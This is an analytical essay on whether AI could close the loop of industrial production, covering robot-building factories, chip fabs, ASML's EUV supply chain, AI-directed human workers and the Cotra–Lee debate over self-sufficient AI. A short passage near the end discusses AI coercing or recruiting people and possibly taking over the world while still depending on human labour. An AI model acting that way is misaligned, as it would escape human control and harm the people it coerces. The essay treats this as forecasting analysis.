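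According to Ellery, the RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, and it can't assemble itself. Ellery considers the motor the most important missing part, because pumps, lathes, drills and vehicles all depend on motors.

His attempts show how hard it is to print a motor. The first design used wires that contract when heated, but the rough layers of printed plastic caused too much friction. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second. He then printed the steel core of a conventional motor in one piece, but the struts between its layers would let wasteful currents flow through it. He had ruled out chip plants, so he considered relays and vacuum tubes for computing. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* reports significant progress on printed motors and control electronics, but a complete machine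 needs much more.

Commercial factories have come closer to closure, though they were not built to achieve it. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, supervised by about 100 people. Freitas and Zachary report that FANUC planned to expand the plant's workforce to 200 within five years, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output. Measured by labour, that would be at least 90% closure.

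FANUC makes robots, the motors and controllers inside them, and machine tools. FANUC says its main site handles everything from machining parts to final testing, and runs some machining for long periods without people. IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* puts the company's output at about 8,000 robots a month. FANUC's operation is probably the closest existing example of machines making the machines that make them. But the processes FANUC lists for the site begin with shaping metal and do not include making steel or chips.

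Newer robot factories give robots more varied work:

- Yaskawa uses AI-equipped robots to assemble others at a plant in Kitakyushu, Japan, that reached full operation in July 2026. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* reports that automatic retries raised the success rate for fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%.
- In UBTECH's Liuzhou factory, humanoids and wheeled robots unstack, load and carry goods alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026).
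- Robots at Agile Robots' plant in Munich assemble other robots, but people still do the final assembly and build the hands, as Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, reports.

NASA's team proposed to reach self-replication in three stages. Robots would first assemble copies from large ready-made units, then from individual components, and finally build the machines that make the components. UBTECH and Agile Robots have not yet automated all of the first stage. FANUC has automated some work from every stage, but people are still involved in design, programming and repair.

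### What AI adds

AI can help most with information closure, because planning and control are mainly knowledge work. It can also make closure easier by redesigning products. The lunar factory's 18-element design needed only 1/66 as much soil as a design using US industry's mix of materials. Using fewer kinds of part also helps. If AI cut the starting list from 1,000 kinds to 500 and m from 0.9 to 0.8, the full list would shrink from 10,000 kinds to 2,500.

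Simpler designs usually perform worse, however. Ellery chose a motor with coils instead of permanent magnets because lunar soil has little of the rare-earth metals that strong magnets need. AI could search far more designs than a human team and might find simpler ones that perform almost as well. But it could not eliminate the need for chips in an industry whose purpose is to run AI, so the last gap in closure would be one of the hardest to fill.

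Programming machine tools is a more immediate use for AI. In the 1970s, a computer-controlled system at Ingersoll-Rand could make about 500 different parts with three operators and a supervisor, compared with about 30 operators for manual machining. Engineers still had to prepare the instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *FANUC and Palladyne target the cost of adapting factory robots*, reports that programming and setup remain barriers for manufacturers and warehouses. In September 2026, FANUC's American branch and the software company Palladyne AI announced a joint effort to reduce these barriers, but gave no measured savings. Machining programs should suit AI well because a factory can easily check them by simulating the cut and then measuring the part.

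AI can also diagnose faults from vibration, temperature or camera images before a machine fails. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) includes such maintenance among the requirements for factories that run unattended. This would save skilled labour and reduce lost production, though a person or machine would still have to replace the worn part.

These abilities could get much more out of existing equipment. A machine tool that now runs 40 hours a week could produce up to four times as much if it ran around the clock. After that, more output would require faster processes or more tools.

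### Tools, materials and time

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a forum post, proposes a small automated workshop that makes both copies of itself and parts for sale. It argues that a machine shop can make any part of itself, given steel, a machinist and enough time, and that electronics can now supply the machinist's intelligence. This is a good account of what AI changes, but the shop would still need its first set of tools, steel and time, and it would have to import its electronics.

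Toyota has estimated that automating its factories could require 400,000 robots, according to Automation World's *Robots Need The Bigger Picture* (2026). At 8,000 robots a month, FANUC would need just over four years to make that many. All the world's industrial robot makers together would need about eight months, if they stopped supplying everyone else. Better software could reduce the number of robots needed, but factories would still have to build the rest.

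New tools also need buildings. In October 2023 Yaskawa planned a 20-billion-yen factory in Kitakyushu to make robots, starting with the motor parts, and to begin operation in 2025, according to Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production* (2023). If this is the plant that reached full operation in July 2026, it took almost three years from the announcement. AI could shorten the planning and help coordinate the builders, but concrete would still need time to set and suppliers would still have to deliver the machines.

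AI on Earth has a large advantage over a seed on the Moon because it starts inside an industry that already makes all its own equipment. It does not have to fit that industry into 100 tonnes or be able to do everything itself before it begins. It can take over one job at a time while people do the rest. The main thing it still needs from outside is then human labour. If machines did 95% of the work, each worker could support 20 times as much production, and at 99%, 100 times as much.

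Industry could therefore grow a great deal before running short of people, if it could train them for the remaining jobs. Under the import rule, once every available worker was doing one of those jobs, further growth would depend on automating more of them. NASA's team thought in 1982 that removing people from industry on Earth entirely was highly unlikely in the near term, because some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected. People still do some of the work today, including assembling the robots' hands in Munich.

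## Chip factories and the machines inside them

An industry trying to make all its own equipment would probably have to import chips for longer than any other part. Chip factories, known as fabs, are among the most automated workplaces in the world. An advanced fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion, takes two to four years to build and contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, which do nearly all the routine production. People install and maintain the machines and work out why they have failed.

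### A wafer's route through a fab

Fabs make many chips on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Overhead hoists carry wafers from machine to machine in closed boxes, each holding a lot of 25. A program called the manufacturing execution system stores each lot's list of process steps, which can number in the thousands. Most steps belong to a cycle that repeats many times, in which one machine adds a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light, a third etches the pattern into the film, and a fourth cleans the wafer.

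Part of a lot's journey might go like this:

1. The system sends the lot to a furnace that grows a layer of oxide on the silicon. Software first checks that the furnace is free, that its recent test results are in range and that its settings match an approved list. It then selects the recipe.
2. Another machine measures the oxide. If the layer seems too thick, the software holds the lot and orders a second measurement, in case the first was wrong.
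3. At a later step, three wafers go ahead of the other 22. The software uses their results to adjust the time, power or pressure for the rest.
4. An engineer wants to test a change, so the system divides the lot into groups, processes each group differently and reunites them afterwards.
5. A wafer breaks. A good system inspects the others for fragments and decides whether to clean them.
6. Near the end of the route, electrical tests show whether the circuits work.

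Nobody has to touch the wafers or choose their next machine. Each wafer takes months to get through the fab, and the machines produce data the whole time. If 1,000 machines each send 250 signals once a second, the fab collects about 125 gigabytes an hour, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a year. Engineers look at very little of this data until something goes wrong.

A humanoid robot would be a poor replacement for any of these machines, which repeat the same movements millions of times, faster and more cleanly than a general-purpose robot could.

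### Repairs and maintenance

Suppose the lift that raises wafers inside one machine starts to stick. Software may detect the fault, but a technician does the rest of the work. The technician lets air into the vacuum chamber, opens it and takes out several parts to find the faulty one. One of three similar parts jams at the end of its travel, and the technician replaces all three because the machine is already open. The machine then has to process test wafers before it can return to production.

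In April 2026, the chip industry association SEMI published a white paper on this kind of work. *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* (Shim) reports that preventive maintenance (the routine inspection, calibration and replacement of parts) still relies heavily on manual work. More than 97% of component logistics, such as packaging and delivery to the machine, is not designed for robots. The industry broadly agrees that automated maintenance needs common standards, but the white paper found an average gap of more than eight years between recognising this need and deploying solutions in fabs.

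SEMI blames the gap on machines that robots cannot easily reach into, unsuitable packaging and data formats that differ between manufacturers. It concludes that the remaining problem is interoperability rather than technology. SEMI develops standards, so it has a reason to emphasise them. Robots' lack of dexterity is also a problem. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* that robots still had difficulty fitting an O-ring (a rubber seal) and driving a screw. He was speaking before the robot advances of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra still has difficulty with contact tasks, and fitting a seal inside a crowded machine is a hard one.

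Robots help with some maintenance. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC tested mobile robots on inspection rounds, and Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot can read gauges and detect air leaks. The equipment maker Lam Research has placed a robot in a customer's fab to help with complex maintenance. According to Semiconductor Engineering, such collaborative robots improve precision but still rely on people to direct them.

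Better repair robots would add only a little to the output of an existing fab. If a machine is out of service 10% of the time, even instant repairs would raise its output by only 11%. Mistakes could easily cancel that gain. A robot that confused two similar seals might ruin wafers or stop a machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In the debate with Cotra, Lee raised a related doubt. He asked whether fabs would run dramatically faster without people and, if not, why automating them would be hugely profitable. Clara Collier, the moderator, replied that American efforts to bring chipmaking home are repeatedly hampered by a shortage of trained workers. Cotra expected some gain in speed but thought the main benefit would be more fabs. Lee's point is convincing for a fab that is already running, while Collier's and Cotra's replies concern expansion. But a company that is expanding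 has time to train people. Entry-level courses for technicians can take eight to ten weeks and a full qualification about two years, and building the fab takes at least as long.

### How an EUV machine works

The most advanced fabs depend on EUV machines. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines and that US-led export restrictions bar it from selling them to China.

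Lithography uses light to copy a pattern from a master, called a mask or reticle, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths can print finer details, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres.

ASML's *Our business strategy* describes how the machine produces this light, which no lamp or laser can emit directly. Droplets of tin fly through a near-vacuum, where a laser flattens each one and then turns it into plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off a burst of EUV light. The latest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second.

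Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors instead of glass lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors from more than 100 precisely engineered layers. The mirrors direct the light onto the mask and then onto the wafer, which moves on a stage so that the machine can print one area after another.

ASML took eight years to raise the power of its light source from one watt, in the first prototype in 2010, to the 250 watts that let chipmakers start large-scale production at 125 wafers an hour. The company demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025, but it expects a commercial version to take some time. AI could shorten the next round of development by replacing some slow simulations. According to ASML, a neural network could cut one simulation of fluid flow in the light source from 24 hours to seconds. Engineers could then compare many more designs,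 although they would still have to build and test the best ones.

ASML buys about 80% of its materials and parts from other companies. It has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, according to its *Strategic report*. Zeiss is the only supplier of the EUV optics, and a second supplier would not make economic sense for parts this unusual. By the end of 2025 ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion, and the newest loans were meant to pay for Zeiss's investment in equipment. An automated industry aiming for full closure would have to replace ASML and all of these suppliers.

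### How much AI could add to chip production

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimated what very capable AI would do for chip production over the next two to three years. The engineer imagined AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, with and without capable humanoid robots. Even with the robots, the growth rate of chip production would rise by only 20% to 30%. For all chips, that means from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1%. For the advanced chips that AI needs, the difference would be:

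| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without such AI | 14% | 5.3 years | 1.48 times |
| Low estimate | 16.8% | 4.5 years | 1.59 times |
| High estimate | 18.2% | 4.1 years | 1.65 times |

After three years, the world's output of advanced chips would be 8% to 11% higher than it otherwise would be, which would not start an explosion in chip production.

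The engineer's first reason is the supply of equipment. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and customers wait more than a year for delivery. AI could plan this work better, but suppliers would still need time to produce more of each specialised part.

The second reason is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new process starts with a low yield, and engineers raise it by making test wafers, finding the defects and changing the process. Simulation cannot yet replace the test wafers because the steps affect each other in ways that nobody fully understands. For example, a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only when the fab runs 1,000 wafers a day, and others leave no trace in the sensor data, so AI would have nothing to analyse until someone ran another test.

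Leading-edge fabs have usually needed one to two years for this stage. If a wafer takes three months to finish, a fab can do only four to eight runs one after another in that time. It can learn faster by starting new runs before the old ones finish and by splitting lots into groups with different settings. AI could choose those settings better, but each test would still take months to produce a final result.

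The third reason is that some processes take a fixed time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. Some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months.

The engineer is moderately confident about these bottlenecks but much less sure what AI could do about them, and calls the 20% to 30% figure a guess. The guess is informed by more than three years of building AI for fabs, but no calculation connects the three reasons to the percentage. The estimate also covers only the period when long delivery times matter most. If new polishing equipment takes two years to arrive, a supplier cannot double its output of mirrors in one year, but it might in five.

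How much robots would help also depends on where they work. The engineer considers them mainly as technicians and builders at fabs, where labour is not the main limit. Capable robots could help more at the thousands of companies that supply the equipment, if a shortage of workers holds those companies back, but the estimate barely covers this possibility.

### ASML's output since then

The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The quarterly figure is wrong, because ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, lists sales of 48 EUV machines in all of 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Sixty-five a year is close to the company's plan for 2026.

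These totals include a few High-NA machines, a newer type whose optics can print finer details. The standard type matters more for current production, and ASML (2026) set out its plans for that type in July:

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 sold | |
| 2025 | 44 sold | 5% |
| 2026 | About 65 planned | 48% |
| 2027 | About 85 planned | 30% |
| 2028 | About 110 under study | 30% |

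ASML plans to achieve part of this increase by building each machine faster. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a few quarters earlier, a machine took about 22 weeks from the start of clean-room work to shipping, and that ASML wants to cut this to 15 or 16. The company is shortening its tests, converting clean-room space from research to production, and working with suppliers to remove delays.

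Each machine takes 22 weeks to build, so producing 65 a year means having about 27 under construction at any time. If each took 15.5 weeks, the same space could produce about 92 a year, enough to meet the 2027 target without new buildings if suppliers delivered enough parts. The gain may be smaller because the 2026 plan may already include some of the improvement.

The shorter tests show that companies can speed up testing more than the engineer assumed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the company could reduce testing and still maintain quality, and that customers were open to it. At least some of the earlier testing was therefore optional, though it made sense when customers were in less of a hurry.

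Chip output depends on all the EUV machines in use, so a rise in the number made each year does not raise chip output by the same percentage. If 300 standard machines were in use at the start of 2026 (a round number for illustration), ASML's planned output would increase the total by 22% in 2026, 23% in 2027 and 24% in 2028. The newer machines are also faster. ASML says its current standard model processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model.

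Newer chips may need more EUV exposures per wafer. A machine that ran nonstop at 230 wafers an hour would make about two million exposures a year. That is enough for 100,000 wafers if each needs 20 exposures, but only 80,000 if the next generation needs 25.

Even so, printing capacity may well grow faster than the 14% a year that the engineer took as the normal rate. If growth starts at 22%, the 20% to 30% boost that the engineer expected from AI would raise it to between 26% and 29%, so ASML's plans are compatible with that estimate. They also show that strong demand can, with ordinary staff, raise the growth rate by more than the engineer expected from AI.

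They also fall well short of the increase that the engineer said would change the argument, from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML also had a head start. At the peak of the Covid boom, it could meet only about half of demand, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). The company then prepared an expansion that it could activate when needed. It is now using that preparation, so the next increase may take longer.

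### Demand, caution and Terafab

In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised investors that the company would do everything possible to avoid becoming a bottleneck. Its expansion plans reassured some analysts in July, but demand kept rising, and in October Fouquet said that planned supply would not fully meet it in 2027 or 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028.

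Some ASML customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. The company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, as Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports. In the meantime, it sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, or 28% of sales. Upgrades raise a chipmaker's output quickly because they don't require a new building or a complete new machine.

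Chipmakers also limit their own growth. A fab that opens after a boom has ended can lose billions, and these companies have been through several booms and collapses. Elon Musk said Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others were comfortable expanding only up to a rate that was "much less than we would like". He gave this as the reason for Terafab, a chip factory planned in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla. Intel has joined the project, and Dassen said in July that ASML's expansion plans allowed for Terafab's needs.

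Van Gerven points out that Terafab could make ASML the bottleneck again. A company willing to take more financial risk can order a fab sooner, but it still has to buy its EUV machines from ASML, like everyone else. If machines are scarce, any that go to Terafab are unavailable to TSMC or Samsung, and total chip production rises only as fast as ASML's output allows.

The supply of AI chips can grow faster than that for a while, because chipmakers can shift production from other products to AI. TNW reports that the shortage of memory for AI is already raising the price of consumer electronics. This source of growth ends once AI uses most of the advanced capacity. Better software can also get more out of existing chips.

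### Where AI already helps

AI helps most in the parts of chipmaking that produce information, such as design. Google has used it to arrange blocks of circuitry in several generations of its AI chips, although outside researchers have disputed how much it improves on conventional software. Design suits AI because a computer can check much of the work before anyone makes the chip. Faults that the checks miss appear only in the finished chip, months later.

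Another example is ASML's use of AI to make mask correction faster and more accurate. The features on an advanced chip are so small that light blurs them, rounding off corners and shortening lines. Engineers compensate by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the printed result is closer to the intended shape. This process, called optical proximity correction, takes a great deal of computation for a whole chip.

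Inside the fab, AI can find defects in images of wafers and help choose where to inspect. It also helps control the machines. ASML's lithography systems produce data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, and a change of a thousandth of a degree can matter when a machine works to within nanometres. The company uses AI to predict how the mask will heat up so that the machine can correct for it.

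The benefit for yield can be large. If defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips without a defect is about

e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. A large AI chip covers about eight. The table shows how much a cleaner process would help.

| Defects per square centimetre | Chips without a defect | Good chips compared with the first row |
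|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.0 times |
| 0.05 | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 0.01 | 92% | 2.1 times |

If AI helped engineers halve the defects in the first row, the fab would get 50% more good chips from the same wafers and machines. In practice the gain is smaller, because makers can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip. Engineers would also have eventually removed many of these defects without AI, so for those defects AI only speeds up the improvement. Yield cannot exceed 100%, so a process that already reaches 70% can produce at most 43% more good chips.

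Better yields and chip designs can increase computing power before any new fab opens, but producing more wafers depends on equipment makers and their suppliers.

AI also helps ASML's engineers diagnose faults. Chatbots search its technical records, and the company is developing AI agents to trace the causes of problems in customers' machines. But ASML says newer, more complex systems such as EUV machines still depend heavily on human expertise. Its engineers check AI's conclusions against the physics of the machine.

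### Knowledge that only the workers have

Lee thought that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving all the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as the settings one particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

Cotra replied that companies could use reinforcement learning to train AI on the work of these experts, because automating it would be profitable. Alternatively, she said, AI could become good enough at learning to work out the missing knowledge from textbooks and experiments.

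The first reply fits the way companies would automate a fab. The experts would still be there, so AI could watch them work, ask questions and learn from their corrections. Fabs also record more of this knowledge than Lee's example implies. Technicians write down which part failed, how they found the fault and what they replaced, and the fab stores these notes alongside data from the machine. Common faults therefore leave many examples for AI to learn from.

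Rare faults leave few records, and a technician's notes may omit the clue that led to the answer. Companies also have less reason to train AI on work done far from the fab. Collier asked about the many components whose makers earn much less than TSMC, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would handle most of that work. The lithography machines alone have 5,100 suppliers behind them, so it matters a good deal whether she is right.

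Cotra's second reply does not rely on experts, but its strength depends on how many experiments AI would have to run. If restoring a process took 20 complete three-month runs in sequence, the fab would need five years. If AI learned enough from each run to finish in five runs, the fab would need 15 months. AI could reduce the number of runs that much by reasoning better or by making better use of sensor data that engineers now ignore, but it would be learning on expensive machines that it could damage.

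Lee's scenario is mainly a problem for self-sufficient AI, which would have to cope after people were gone. AI that improves itself while people still run the fabs can rely on their knowledge before it has learned everything they know. ASML's repair system suggests how AI and people could divide the work. Edison Alameda, a support engineer in Arizona, studies data from a faulty EUV machine remotely and coordinates the response while other engineers work on the machine. Local teams solve about 95% of problems this way and ask the company's regional network for help with the rest. Much of Alameda's part is knowledge work, which AI could probably take over well before robots could replace the engineers at the machine.

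## People as the hands of AI

If AI took over the remote half of ASML's repairs, people would still do all the physical work, but AI would decide what they did. Premise 2 is right that making chips and building power plants takes physical work, but people can do that work under AI's direction long before robots can.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes AI-directed human labour as the likely first stage of rapid industrial growth, before fully automated factories, because this stage would require AI to improve only at knowledge work.

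### From camera to earpiece

Under Forethought's proposal, workers would carry sensors, such as a phone with a camera and microphone, and AI would give each of them advice as they worked. AI would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run. On a large project, it would track everyone's progress and change the plan when something ran late.

Take the sticking wafer lift in a chip factory. An AI-directed repair might go like this:

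1. AI compares the machine's sensor data with earlier faults and picks out the parts most likely to have failed.
2. It sends a technician with the right tools and spares.
3. The technician opens the chamber. AI looks at the camera image and says through an earpiece which connector to undo.
4. The technician undoes it, and AI checks the new image before giving the next instruction.
5. AI keeps the recording, so the next repair of this kind can start from a better plan.

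This arrangement avoids the worst weaknesses of AI in robotics because the technician supplies the balance, sense of touch and quick corrections. GPT-6 Astra's 40-second delays would make a humanoid robot fall over, but they are tolerable when the AI only has to choose the next connector.

However, instructions cannot replace practice. A novice with an earpiece could probably change a filter, but would need practice to weld well. AI also has to know how to do a job to give instructions for it, so the tacit knowledge of chip workers would be a problem here too.

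### What people already do for AI

Ginkgo's laboratory came close to this arrangement. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and staff loaded the plates and supplied some of the extra reagents it asked for. But when GPT-5 noticed that identical wells gave different results, the staff had to find the cause, so they contributed judgement as well as manual work.

One AI laboratory already uses wearable sensors to record plumbing, heating and electrical repairs, which it offers for free in three cities, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. The laboratory wants the video for training robots, but the same recordings could help train AI to guide a human plumber.

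AI advice does not always make skilled people faster. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about an early METR trial in which AI slowed software developers down. She did not expect that result to last, and models have improved a great deal since. But a technician with both hands inside a machine may find constant instructions even more distracting than a programmer does.

A good trial would give technicians the same repairs and one kind of help each: a manual, AI guidance, or an expert on a video call. It would record the time taken, the mistakes and any damage. If the expert's advice worked and the AI's did not, the AI would need to improve. If neither worked, the job would need an experienced person on the spot.

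An AI agent with money can already arrange simple physical work without a robot by hiring people directly. In February, *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) described RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can post a job and hold the payment until someone has done it. The company suggests tasks such as inspecting a shop front or collecting a package. By December, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries. This number is weak evidence of how many jobs people have done for AI, because a profile is only an offer to work and human customers can post jobs too. Repairing a chip factory would be harder to arrange, since the agent would need a trained person and the owner's permission to let that person in.

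### The tenfold estimate

Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace anyone. The estimate multiplies three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run firms | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | About 2 times |
| Total | 12 times, rounded down to about 10 |

The first factor is based partly on wages. US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, so the best-paid earn twice as much as the worst-paid. But moving someone from the middle of that range to the top would raise their wage by only a third, and wages also vary for reasons other than output, such as the local cost of living. Forethought has better evidence from studies of output within firms, which suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. To double output, AI would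 have to bring everybody up to the top of that range, or push some people past it. That would be hard to achieve through advice, because some of the difference comes from strength, dexterity and effort. On a production line that moves at a fixed speed, a faster worker would not raise output.

The factor for better-run firms is the largest and the least certain. Forethought says top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and expects AI to close much of the gap through better planning and organisation. How much AI could close depends on why the top firms are more productive. A weaker firm can copy a schedule or a way of checking parts within weeks. If the top firm has newer machines, someone has to build more of them before the weaker firm can buy them. If the top firm has a famous brand, its sales per worker may be high even though its factory is ordinary. Some top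 firms may also have hired the best workers, in which case Forethought has counted part of their advantage twice.

Even methods that can be copied take time to adapt to a new factory. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so while performing tasks inside real organisations. Each factory has its own machines, suppliers and habits, so AI would have to learn some of this site by site. But a human manager who moves to a new firm can improve only that firm, while one AI system could work in thousands of factories and apply what it learned in each to the others, so good methods should spread faster than they do now.

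The last factor assumes that AI takes over office work and that many office workers move to manual jobs. If there were as many office workers as manual workers, all the office workers would have to switch to double the manual workforce, and if half switched, it would grow by only 50%. Manual wages would probably rise if physical labour became the scarcest input, and live instructions would shorten the training. But some people would be too old or unwell for the work, or unwilling to move to where the factories are. Others could live on savings or state support, and many of those who switched might choose to cook or care for people instead of making machines.

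Additional workers also need equipment. The next table shows the results if each gain reaches all, half or a quarter of the increase that Forethought expects. The last row holds equipment fixed and gives it the same weight as labour, using the Cobb–Douglas formula from the discussion of research speed, so quadrupling effective labour only doubles output.

| | Full gains | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
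| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Output if equipment keeps pace | 12 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Output with the same equipment | 6 | 3 | 1.9 |

Even the most cautious of these cases would nearly double physical output. But Forethought's factors describe average firms, and AI production depends on unusual ones. TSMC and ASML already lead their industries, so they have no better firm to copy. Leading chip factories also run day and night, so they have no idle night shift for extra staff to fill. This fits the Samsung engineer's guess that even AI with capable robots would only modestly speed up the growth of chip production.

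Construction crews and the thousands of smaller suppliers have more room to improve. They could also hire far more people, because the chip industry employs a small part of the world's workforce and could more than double its staff if it paid enough. If better planning and extra shifts let the makers of mirrors, pumps and valves deliver twice as many parts, ASML could build more machines, but only after those parts had moved through the supply chain.

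The tenfold gain would also happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. Forethought expects further growth to depend on robots, but the temporary boost could help build them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to be better than any human expert at remote work in the early 2030s, and that such AI could use human labour to build robots for itself. She thought these robots might be able to run and repair the whole chain of chip production within a year or two. That seems too fast if robot production starts from a low level, since even Epoch AI's surge scenario takes three years to reach millions of humanoids a year. Her timing would be more realistic if factories had already expanded before such AI arrived, or if AI-directed workers could build new ones much faster than people do today.

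### How many people AI still needs

In the debate with Lee, Cotra asked about a milestone weaker than self-sufficient AI, in which a thousand people with no special training would wear cameras and earpieces and AI would tell them what to do. Lee agreed that willing people could keep an AI-run society going in roughly this way, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, which is also Cotra's guess for the number who sustain AI today.

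Cotra then said she was picturing millions of robots, with thousands of people doing the awkward jobs left over. Lee still thought thousands of people would be far too few. A robot might do 99% of a task, he argued, but someone has to be there for the last 1%, and those tasks are scattered. They include mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. If AI needs something from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. Lee did not know whether the number of people needed would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

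Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that 30 million people sustain AI today, a round number within Cotra's guess, and that the amount of AI stays the same:

| Share of the labour done by machines | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Reducing the number of people needed to thousands would thus take about 99.99% automation, and if the AI population grew tenfold, the same level of automation would require ten times as many people. Spreading the work across many sites raises the number further. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes a little over four people working 40-hour weeks, so 10,000 sites staffed this way would employ about 42,000 people, even if they rarely had anything to do.

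There are ways to reduce this need for people. A mine with a stockpile can wait a few days for a travelling repair crew. A distant operator can steer a robot on the site if its body is good enough and only its AI fails. AI production also doesn't need everything that a modern economy makes, though Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Lee is probably right that it will be a long time before thousands of people are enough. His case for tens of millions is weaker, because it requires AI and robots to save very little labour overall, while he expects them to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs.

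The exact number of people AI needs matters most for questions about control. Cotra pointed out that if AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to coerce enough of them or recruit volunteers. Planned Obsolescence adds that AI could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. For self-improvement, it matters more whether enough people are willing to do the work, and tens of millions already do it for wages.

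### When AI could do without people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. But he said before the debate that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so most of the gap between their forecasts comes from disagreement about robots and factories.

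Cotra (2026) writes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that this kind of disagreement is common, and that many people who expect very capable AI soon also expect it to take a long time to transform the physical world. To make the difference measurable, she imagines that AI takes over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each year. AI-directed laboratory workers could raise that number before general-purpose robots were ready, but the experiments themselves would limit the increase.

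In an April 2026 post, Cotra also gave dates for her six milestones. Redwood Research reports her median dates for two of them as early 2030 and mid-2032. The other entries in the table follow the order and rough intervals in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026).

| Milestone | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Within a couple of years |
| AI research parity | Early 2030 |
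| AI research supremacy | Within about a year of research parity |
| AI production adequacy | After research supremacy |
| AI production parity | Mid-2032 |
| AI production supremacy | After production parity |

These dates imply faster progress than her forecast in the debate, where she put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at 50%. AI that had reached production parity would probably be close to self-sufficient already, so the mid-2032 date implies a median of about six years.

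Her medians are about two and a half years apart, but she may expect a shorter wait. Forecasts like these usually have a long tail of late dates, and Redwood Research explains that this makes the difference between two medians larger than the median wait. In its own forecasts, the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, while the median wait between the two is about 1.75 years. Its median for a milestone that is like production parity but also includes the ability to win wars is late 2034.

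The forecast dates for research may already be too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's report on Anthropic, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its AI and lose its researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI, which is close to research parity. Cotra wrote in November that a simple extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, would bring superintelligence within a year. Others expect slower progress. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

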